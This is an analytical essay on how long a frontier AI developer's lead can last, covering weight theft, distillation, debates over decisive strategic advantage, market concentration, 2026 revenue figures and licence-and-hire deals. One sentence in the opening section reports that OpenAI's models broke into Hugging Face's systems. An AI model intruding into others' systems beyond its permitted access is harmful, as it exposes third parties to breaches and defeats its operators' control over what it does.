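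Theft can erase a lead much faster. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A single theft gives the thief all the progress built into that model, however fast the leader was moving, so thefts needn't become more frequent to matter. But the stolen copy becomes outdated, and a rival that stole the latest model every six months would be using one that was three months old on average. The rival would also need enough chips to run it.

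AI may make it easier to steal from a leading developer. OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face's systems, although a leader with better AI than its attackers might also defend itself better. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the big developers had said to him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". His account is second-hand, and he didn't name the experts. If they are right, a lead over Chinese developers is less secure than a lead over American ones, which have no intelligence service to steal for them.

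Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and the only access it requires is a customer account. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and it hides the full chains of thought of its reasoning models so that competitors can't train on them. Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's recent research fairly well, because each new model's answers reflect its latest abilities. But the follower has to collect the answers and finish a training run, and by then the leader may have a better model. Distillation also depends on the leader selling access to its models.

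Secrecy can't stop followers from making the same discoveries on their own. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu 2022), a student dissertation, adds that a rival needs only enough technology to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate everyone. As AI research speeds up, followers that have their own AIs doing research also make discoveries faster. A follower with chips and methods equal to the leader's then stays a fixed time behind, even if nothing leaks.

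### Can one project outpace the world that supplies it?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could outgrow everyone else. Hanson thought this very unlikely because a project buys its computers and power from outsiders and gets most of its ideas from them too, so it tends to grow at about the pace of the economy around it. He expected useful AI to need a great deal of knowledge, which many organisations would build up and trade.

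Yudkowsky thought a project could eventually need outsiders much less, because an AI able to redesign itself would produce its own improvements. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could easily exchange what they had learned, so projects might have little to trade.

Today's AI gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote and run on chips that most developers buy, which fits Hanson's picture. But much of their ability comes from one fairly simple, general method, which fits Yudkowsky's better. Distillation counts against Yudkowsky's doubts that AI projects could exchange what their systems learn, since a follower can use it to transfer some of what a rival's model has learned without knowing how the rival built it.

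Christiano had argued that inventors normally spread their technology because they profit from selling it. He later predicted that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In August 2019 Kokotajlo accepted that forecast for the sake of argument, but still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

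He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. His example was Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910, though one reader objected that the tanks would have run out of fuel. By his reasoning, if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years.

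Kokotajlo argued that a company could keep such a lead because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would still work at roughly their present speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. He also argued that the leader would not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company covered the losses.

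In his model, each project can use all public discoveries plus the ones it has kept to itself. So the project with the most private discoveries always has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world together discovers far more.

Christiano replied that companies use each other's private technology as well as public ideas and their own secrets. They pay for that technology, and a project that sells nothing has less money to buy it. AI projects lost little by selling little in 2019 because they made little of value. Once their technology became valuable, those that traded would grow "radically faster" than those that used it only in-house. He thought this would hold even if every idea were public, because a project also needs machines, energy and other physical goods. He also thought AI progress came mostly from compute, energy, data and other software, which a project has to pay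 for, rather than from a few brilliant people talking to each other.

Kokotajlo thought that investors or governments would fund a project close to human-level AI for several years without asking for a profit. Armies routinely keep their technology secret, and companies in very competitive industries sometimes do. He also suggested that a leader could spy on the rest of the world more easily than the rest of the world could spy on the leader. If the followers formed a coalition and shared their research, it would include so many people that some would leak or sell its secrets. Christiano doubted that better protection from spies would normally make up for what a company loses by not trading.

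The programmer Wei Dai argued that hoarding AI would be too expensive for one company. If AI research made the economy grow that fast, he reasoned, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into it, and even Google couldn't spend on that scale without earning something back soon. Kokotajlo found this persuasive, reasoning that the backers who could afford the leading project one year would be very poor three years later compared with whoever was funding AI by then.

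But Dai also suggested that a company could get around this by selling what its AI does without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. Kokotajlo agreed, and most frontier developers now operate this way. This answers much of Christiano's objection, since the leader can earn money while keeping its methods secret. The main weakness is distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the answers the leader's AI gives.

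Christiano and Kokotajlo never settled whether a company could pull ahead of its rivals, but they came closer to agreeing about countries. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He said that a project with more computers than everyone else combined would already have to be a large part of the world economy, and that he would call it a coalition of states.

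### The mistake in the argument

In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he thought none of his critics had noticed.

If the leader has 100 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

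The lag doesn't shrink if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, the lag falls sharply, as it would if most of the cars' acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both equally. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

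The correction seriously weakens the case for a runaway leader in a gradual takeoff that many companies share, but it matters much less for a software intelligence explosion inside one company, where most new ideas come from the company's own AI. The share of its progress that a leader makes in-house may therefore be more informative than the size of its initial lead. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough, though he acknowledged that he hadn't studied these questions in detail.

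One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo said it might. In the example above, the leader still has its 100 secret ideas when the lag falls to five weeks, but it has less time to use them before the follower has them too.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, the economist who co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks, has suggested that an intelligence explosion could even help the followers. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. It would take the lead after spending far less, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asked whether OpenAI had any legal or technical means of preventing this.

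The argument shows how a follower could catch up cheaply, but OpenAI had GPT-8 first. It can start on GPT-9 before it sells GPT-8 to anyone, and it has unpublished know-how from the earlier models. The follower can overtake OpenAI only if it has more chips or better ideas, or if OpenAI pauses development.

OpenAI could also decide not to sell GPT-8. People who answered Whitfill expected developers to use their best models internally and sell weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or products made by AI. A developer could also limit how much outsiders use its models, which would make it hard for them to run large numbers of AI researchers, since that takes a lot of compute. A customer trying to run as many agents as Anthropic runs internally would be easy to notice unless it spread the work across many accounts. Anthropic already applies a milder restriction by degrading its models'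 answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

If the leader waits three months before renting out each new model, followers that rely on renting it will lag by at least three months, no matter how quickly they copy.

How much revenue a company loses by holding back its best model depends on how close its competitors are. A leader far ahead can keep that model internal and sell its second-best, which is still better than anything its rivals offer. It gives up little revenue, so Christiano's objection is much weaker in this case. A leader only weeks ahead will lose customers to competitors if it holds back its best model. Keeping models internal therefore works best for a company that already has a large lead, unless a government forces it to give others access.

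### When the followers have AI too

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the strongest objection is diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China could grow so much faster than the United States for decades. Spies and hackers are hard to stop, and anyone who buys a robot or a phone can take it apart to see how it works.

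Davidson also expects the leading country to lose much of its advantage through trade. AI supplies thinking, but the factories, raw materials and workers it needs to be useful are spread around the world. For example, American AI might direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which German engineers could then study. If several American developers competed for this business, the German companies might even keep most of the gains. Banning such sales would cost the AI developers a lot of revenue and might send customers to their Chinese competitors. He calls diffusion the part of his argument he is least certain about.

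He thinks a company leaks less than a country because it is more likely to act as a single unit and can refuse trades that would help others catch up. A country contains many businesses, each with a reason to sell even if the sale helps foreign competitors. England banned the export of its early industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs out. A single developer has fewer ways to leak, but it is also less self-sufficient than a country, as Hanson has long argued. For example, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the follower instead.

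In the discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo repeated his earlier claim that copying happens at human speed. He argued that if one country's progress became 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still take about as long as before to dissect and imitate its products. Davidson questioned this, arguing that if AI makes designing a new product 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since the copier can learn from the finished product.

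Kokotajlo had been imagining followers without advanced AI, while Davidson had been imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo granted that AI could make copying almost 100 times faster if every country had equally good AI. But he argued that a follower six months behind would have worse AI, so it would copy products faster than people do but more slowly than the leader invents new ones. Each product would probably be obsolete by the time the follower had copied it.

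Davidson estimated that if progress were as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo had helped write, a developer six months behind would have a millionth of the leader's effective compute. That implies a doubling about every nine days. He thought the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter, and he accepted that the follower might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected the follower to get equally good AI once the software gains ran out. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead, it would have time to recover.

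They also disagreed about how much spying matters. Kokotajlo expected spying to fall sharply once AIs replaced a developer's staff, because no human spy could join the team. Davidson agreed that it would fall, but thought spies and hackers had always played a small part in the spread of methods between developers. Sales and public announcements had probably done more than theft to spread o1's methods, and a leader can stop that kind of spread only by giving up customers and publicity.

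### Why today's lags may not last

The four-month lag and the seven-week stays come from models that developers have released or let others test. Epoch's table lists an AI co-mathematician from Google DeepMind as unreleased, without a score. If developers hold back their best general models for longer, the published lag could remain at four months while the actual lag grows.

Today's lags also reflect a period when companies shared much of their progress. They learned from the same public research, hired from the same group of people and bought similar chips. An intelligence explosion inside one company would depend much less on these shared sources. Its closest competitors might still keep up if they had strong AI researchers of their own. Followers that depend on open publications and other companies' outputs would be more likely to fall behind, because the leader can cut off both.

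OpenAI led for about a year with GPT-4, while several rivals kept enough money, staff and chips to overtake it. This is good evidence that a long lead can be harmless when progress is slow, but we can infer little from it about a lead of a year, or even four months, during which AI does most of the research.

Copying could become faster too. Davidson's argument suggests that a follower's own AI would help it imitate the leader, and a single theft of weights could erase months of the leader's advantage in an afternoon. The followers most at risk of being left behind are those whose AI is too weak to do useful research when the explosion begins. A company that is only a few weeks behind by then, and has as many chips as the leader, can keep up without copying anything.

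## Whether the market for frontier AI tends towards a single seller

Keeping pace with the leader's research takes money. If all customers moved to the best model, the other developers would lose the revenue that funds their next models, and the leader could become the only seller without buying any of them. Economists call a market winner-take-all when a small advantage leads to one seller making nearly all the sales.

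*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, such as Google and Facebook. Platforms became dominant through economies of scale, network effects, data from users and customers' reluctance to switch. AI developers have similar economies of scale but weaker network effects, since ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to one person when another joins. The comparison also shows why today's fierce competition may not last. Many platforms competed at a loss for years before most dropped out and one or a few dominated the market.

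In the first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra expected a highly concentrated market with few developers at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then far ahead, and at the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on GPT-4, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. But by November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which showed that a newcomer could still enter if it was willing to spend enough.

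### Room for a second seller

Training a frontier model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing, and each answer is cheap to produce. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A year later, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-4o. The same model can write code, plan holidays and edit text, so a developer can spread its training costs over many kinds of customer.

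An example shows how many sellers such a market can support. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier AI, and the chips and power needed to serve them cost $40 billion, which leaves $60 billion. Each developer must also spend $25 billion a year on research and training, however much it sells. If the sellers share the market equally and prices stay the same, they earn the following.

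| Number of sellers | Left for each after serving costs | Profit after research and training |
|---|---|---|
| One | $60 billion | $35 billion |
| Two | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Three | $20 billion | −$5 billion |

The market can support two sellers but not three. The second seller needs about 42 per cent of the market to break even. With only 30 per cent, it would have $18 billion a year left after serving costs, which is $7 billion too little to cover its other costs unless it found a cheaper way to build a competitive model.

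Competition also tends to lower prices. If the two equal sellers cut prices by 10 per cent and sold no more than before, they would only just break even. If lower prices attracted enough extra use to keep total spending at $100 billion (a price elasticity of demand of 1), they could cut prices by up to 20 per cent and still break even.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. It estimates a short-run price elasticity just above 1, which means that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 per cent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds a much weaker relationship, in which a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But it compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often worse, so it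 probably understates how much use rises when a developer cuts the price of a good model.

If the two models were identical, each seller could keep undercutting the other until the price barely covered the cost of serving customers. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI prices in 2024 were close to it. Neither seller could recover $25 billion of research costs at such prices. A second seller can survive more easily if some customers prefer its model, or if the leader doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone. It can also survive if it has another source of money. Google can pay for its models from advertising revenue, and OpenAI can ask investors to cover its losses.

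The number of sellers also depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of staying in it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier training has roughly tripled each year. If research costs in the example tripled each year while the market doubled, there would be room for only one seller after a year and none after three. If both tripled, there would still be room for two. Korinek and Vipra didn't know whether the market or the costs would grow faster.

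In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was a little over 4 times as high. But it has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the market grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, the company will have a strong incentive to charge low prices to keep its data centres full, which would make it harder for a second seller to compete.

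### Does success make the next success easier?

A developer can use feedback from its customers to improve its AI, which then attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model of this loop. It assumes that customers care about how good an AI is compared with its rivals, so an improvement by one company makes the others' existing AIs less valuable. In the economic model, if companies gain useful data faster than old data loses its value, even equal competitors eventually separate into a winner and losers.

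That result holds only if user data matters enough. Korinek and Vipra think user data helps, but isn't the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the company that is behind, if each extra piece of data adds much less than the last. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the market for AI's answers from the markets for its training data and for the data it uses to produce each answer. A company could dominate one of these markets without dominating the others.

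*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) assumes that several developers divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding, each trying to beat the others' models as often as possible. If investment in a skill has diminishing returns, the developers' performance can converge. The paper also finds that use has become more spread out across developers. Its model leads to a different outcome from Zhang and Zhang's mainly because theirs has a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

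A leader can also give away its advantage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers a first developer that chooses how open to make its model before a competitor enters. If it makes the model too open, it loses to the newcomer in the second period. If it expects to lose anyway, it may still make the model as open as possible, because openness raises its first-period profit.

### Customers and suppliers who want a choice

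Sending a request to a different company's model is technically easy. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were using several models than before, but most still relied on one for the bulk of their work. They also found that no model was best for every use and that the leading models and developers changed often.

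Large companies seem even less willing to switch providers. According to figures quoted in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent and Google's rose from 7 to 21 per cent.

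These figures are compatible because the market was growing so fast. Companies kept their old suppliers and added new ones, so a developer could lose market share without losing many customers. This reluctance to switch gives a follower time to improve, but once growth slows, it will protect whichever developers are ahead then.

Open-weight models limit how much any seller can charge. In a 2026 version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones. The discount can be smaller near the frontier. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Running a standard set of tests cost only 29 per cent less with Kimi K3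 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 was less than half as fast.

Taboga argues that open-weight models move profits to other parts of the industry instead of eliminating them. Customers also pay for reliable service, convenient products and a supplier they trust. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, shares in the smaller Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35 and 17 per cent, while Alibaba and Tencent lost less than 2 per cent each. Other news affected markets on those days, so the release may not explain all of the difference. Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. Open models can therefore prevent a monopoly on AI while still favouring large companies with their own customers and data centres.

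The companies that sell chips and cloud computing also benefit from having several developers as customers, because a single developer could bargain harder over prices or design its own chips. In 2024 OpenAI asked its new investors, including the chip company Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* reports that in 2026 Nvidia planned to put about $10 billion into Anthropic's stock-market listing. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others that sell Anthropic chips or cloud services planned to invest $26 billion in total. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the earlier example, suppliers can pay part of the second seller's losses and earn some of the money back when it buys their products.

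### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, largely because of Claude Code, a tool that writes software. The Anthropic figures below come from its regulatory filing, as reported by Financial Express, Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* and the research firm Sacra. The OpenAI figures come from what it told its investors, as reported by CzechCrunch and by Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Some figures are calculated from others, such as OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, which is derived from its loss and its profit margin.

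| 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | no figure |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | about $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI record cloud sales differently. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue in some contracts, whereas OpenAI leaves out its partners' share, according to a Reuters report carried by Mediafax. This makes Anthropic look larger, but it probably doesn't explain the whole revenue gap, because partners would have to keep 41 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue for the two companies' revenues to be equal.

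The losses aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI's figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, while Anthropic's includes it. Counting share pay would raise OpenAI's third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic's much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months is also misleading, since $94 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar contracts.

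OpenAI responded by cutting prices. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). An Economist article carried by Minval reports that discounts helped OpenAI double its sales to businesses in the third quarter. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue had risen from about 45 per cent in the first quarter to 63 per cent in the second, but it stayed there in the third. OpenAI also released better models, so the price cuts may be only part of the reason.

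OpenAI loses money partly because it spends more than Anthropic, not only because it sells less. It spent about $21 billion in the third quarter, excluding pay in shares, compared with Anthropic's $17.5 billion. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom only about 100 million pay, and OpenAI also works on images, voice and devices. A narrower business might keep up with Anthropic while spending less.

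Anthropic isn't making monopoly profits. It spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* attributes much of its operating loss to $5 billion of compute secured through expensive short-term contracts. The chip shortage also limits how quickly Anthropic can take customers from OpenAI. Some of its revenue comes from customers who distil Claude, so it may be earning money by helping its future competitors.

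Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may not last. One reason Axios gave in June was that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). But investors are becoming less willing to fund OpenAI's losses. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, including a promise of up to $50 billion from Amazon, but an autumn funding round raised less than half of its original $30 billion target. In October, OpenAI also told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

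The record since 2023 is strong evidence that the first company to lead does not automatically take the whole market. OpenAI had the best-known product, more revenue than its rivals and a powerful partner, and still lost first place. The record is weaker evidence that several developers will survive. The market could narrow to two or three companies if investors stop funding the others, and the platforms' history suggests that this can happen after years of intense competition.

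### How an explosion could change the market

Korinek and Vipra warn that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research could let one developer dominate the market and, in an intelligence explosion, leave one large monopoly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how much each developer's AI helps its own research and how much it helps other developers. In the model, closed laboratories' AI helps their own research a lot but helps other closed laboratories little, which is the arrangement most likely to let one get far ahead of the rest.

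So far, using AI to do AI research hasn't made Anthropic a monopolist. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, but the company's revenue grew no faster than OpenAI's that quarter. This doesn't show that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, and better models may increase sales only after a delay.

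Suppose that, in the earlier example, a stronger loop let the leader serve customers with an eighth as much compute as the follower, though their models were equally good. The leader could then serve the whole market for $5 billion instead of $40 billion. If it cut prices until customers paid only $40 billion for the same amount of use, the follower could no longer pay for any research, while the leader would still make $10 billion after its own research costs. With a 1.7-fold efficiency advantage, closer to what a three-month lead provides today, the leader would lose $8.5 billion a year at those prices. An explosion could therefore make it profitable to drive out rivals when ordinary competition does not. A smaller advantage could be enough if lower prices brought in many new customers.

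The leader would need enough chips to serve all these customers, and the price war would have to last until the follower ran out of money. A follower three months behind would reach the same efficiency three months later, and OpenAI has already survived two consecutive quarters with losses above $10 billion. The leader is therefore unlikely to bankrupt a well-funded rival during a takeoff that lasts only a few months. A takeoff of several years would give the leader more time to do this, but it would also give rivals more time to catch up.

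The leading developer might not want the whole market. Any chip it uses to serve customers is unavailable for research, and during an intelligence explosion the research could be worth far more. It might then raise prices or turn customers away, losing market share to weaker competitors while its technical lead grew.

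## How large companies have gained control over AI developers

A large company can benefit from an AI developer's work without outselling the developer. It can buy the developer outright, license its technology and hire its key staff (a licence-and-hire deal, or reverse acqui-hire), or buy a minority stake and sell the developer the compute it needs. Each route gives the large company something different.

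| | Outright purchase | Licence-and-hire deal | Minority stake with compute supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Everyone, until they resign | The people the buyer hires | Nobody |
| Technology | All of it | A right to use it, which others may also have | Only what a separate contract grants |
| Compute | The developer's chips, to which the buyer can add its own | Usually none | None, since the investor supplies it to the developer |
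| Votes and board seats | All | Usually none | Few or none |
| Customers | All, unless they leave | Usually none | None, though the investor may resell the developer's models |

### Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, when the London company was three years old and had hardly any revenue. DeepMind aimed to build AGI, a goal its co-founder Demis Hassabis had stated at a conference near San Francisco in August 2010, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google*. Neither company published the price, which press reports put at between $400 million and $650 million.

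DeepMind's founders also wanted a say in how Google used their technology, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that a contract between the two companies gave this board final control over any AGI that DeepMind built. Google never named the board's members, and according to later accounts it met only once.

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win back some independence. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, they asked for a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist because it depended on its parent company's money. In 2019 Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

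In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis runs the combined group, which builds the Gemini models. Google had left DeepMind fairly free for nine years, but was able to reorganise it when it needed a competitor to ChatGPT.

Much of this account comes from unnamed insiders, and the contract is not public. If it still exists, nobody has tested it, because it concerns an AI that DeepMind hasn't built. An intelligence explosion inside DeepMind would be the first test, just when Google would have the most to gain from ignoring the board.

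Google did not keep everyone who joined it when it bought DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, left Google in 2022 and helped start Inflection AI, which built a competing chatbot. Two years later he moved to Microsoft and took most of Inflection's staff with him.

### Purchases in 2026

In the largest recent purchase of a frontier developer, SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk already ran both companies, and no reluctant owner had to be persuaded to sell. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that SpaceX's valuation rose from $800 billion the year before to $1.25 trillion after the merger. The deal gave xAI access to a much richer company's money, but it did not reduce the number of independent frontier developers the way a Google purchase of Anthropic would.

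SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI. The purchase gave SpaceX programmers as customers, and a record of how people use AI to write code can help train a coding model. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web, and promised to keep it open. Hugging Face runs the website where developers publish most open-weight models. Its owner could make it harder for followers to share their work, even though Hugging Face doesn't build frontier models.

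### Nvidia and Groq

Groq, which former Google engineers founded in 2016, designed chips for inference, which means running a trained model. It supplied AI developers and was not one itself, but its agreement with Nvidia is the best-documented licence-and-hire deal because Nvidia had to describe it in its accounts.

Nvidia and Groq announced the deal on 24 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology and planned to build it into its own products. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that about 90 per cent of the employees were expected to follow. Groq's finance chief stayed to run the remaining company.

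Axios reported that Nvidia's deal with Groq would pay most of Groq's shareholders as if the company were worth $20 billion, with about 85 per cent of the money up front and the rest during 2026. That was almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier, even though the existing shareholders kept ownership of the company.

Nvidia's annual report gives a lower total of $17 billion. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The remaining $3 billion or so may be the Nvidia shares that Groq's former staff receive only if they stay, which accountants would normally treat as pay for future work.

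Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion, or 85 per cent, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any separate asset. Goodwill includes the value of a team of experienced engineers, which suggests that Nvidia mainly wanted the people and what they could build together. American accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia must have accounted for the deal as one, though competition law may classify it differently.

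Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon wrote that Nvidia's non-exclusive licensing deal with Groq might "keep the fiction of competition alive", in a note quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Two US senators wrote that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name", according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* reports that Nvidia responded to such criticism by saying the deal rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers, while the Justice Department examined whether it was structured to avoid a merger review.

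Groq survived. In August 2026 Groq (2026) announced a funding round that valued it at $3.5 billion, about half its valuation the previous September. It had 13 data centres and six million developers as users, and Nvidia planned to invest. But Groq, which had offered customers an alternative to Nvidia's chips, now belongs to Nvidia's network of cloud partners and helps to sell those chips. It said the new money would serve customers who want clusters of Nvidia hardware. Other chip companies may still be able to license Groq's design, but they would have to develop it further without most of the engineers who know it.

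### Other licence-and-hire deals

Several large technology companies have done the same with businesses that build models or AI products. In the table, the price of the Inflection deal comes from IEEE ComSoc, the price of the Windsurf deal comes from The National Law Review, and the other prices come from press reports.

| Deal | Price | What the buyer obtained | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
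| Microsoft and Inflection AI (2024) | About $650 million | Use of its models and most of its staff | A smaller company serving businesses |
| Amazon and Adept (2024) | About $330 million | A licence, the chief executive and part of the team | A small remnant |
| Google and Character.AI (2024) | About $2.7 billion | A licence, both founders and some researchers | The chatbot app and most of the staff |
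| Meta and Scale AI (2025) | About $14.3 billion | A 49 per cent stake without votes, and the chief executive | A business that prepares training data |
| Google and Windsurf (2025) | $2.4 billion | A licence, the chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers | The coding product and most of the staff, which another start-up bought days later |

Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper who had left Google in 2021 to found the start-up. Meta both hired from Scale AI and bought a minority stake in it. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to lead Meta's AI laboratory but kept his seat on Scale's board, IEEE ComSoc reports. Such a deal can drive away customers that compete with the buyer. Scale had sold training data to several of Meta's competitors, and Google, its largest customer, soon made plans to leave.

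Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all trained their own models, but none led the field when the deals came, and keeping up with OpenAI and Google would have cost them far more than they had raised. The deals removed possible challengers and gave the start-ups' researchers access to much more compute. Nobody can know how much competition was lost, because that depends on whether the start-ups would have survived alone.

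A licence-and-hire deal can be very quick. Nvidia announced its agreement with Groq 32 days before its financial year ended on 25 January 2026, and its accounts for that year already include the deal. A leader in a fast takeoff could therefore complete one before a follower three months behind had caught up. It is less clear that the deal would be worth the money, because it mainly transfers staff, who become less important once AI does most of the research. The leader would then want the rival's data centres, which the rival normally keeps.

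### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

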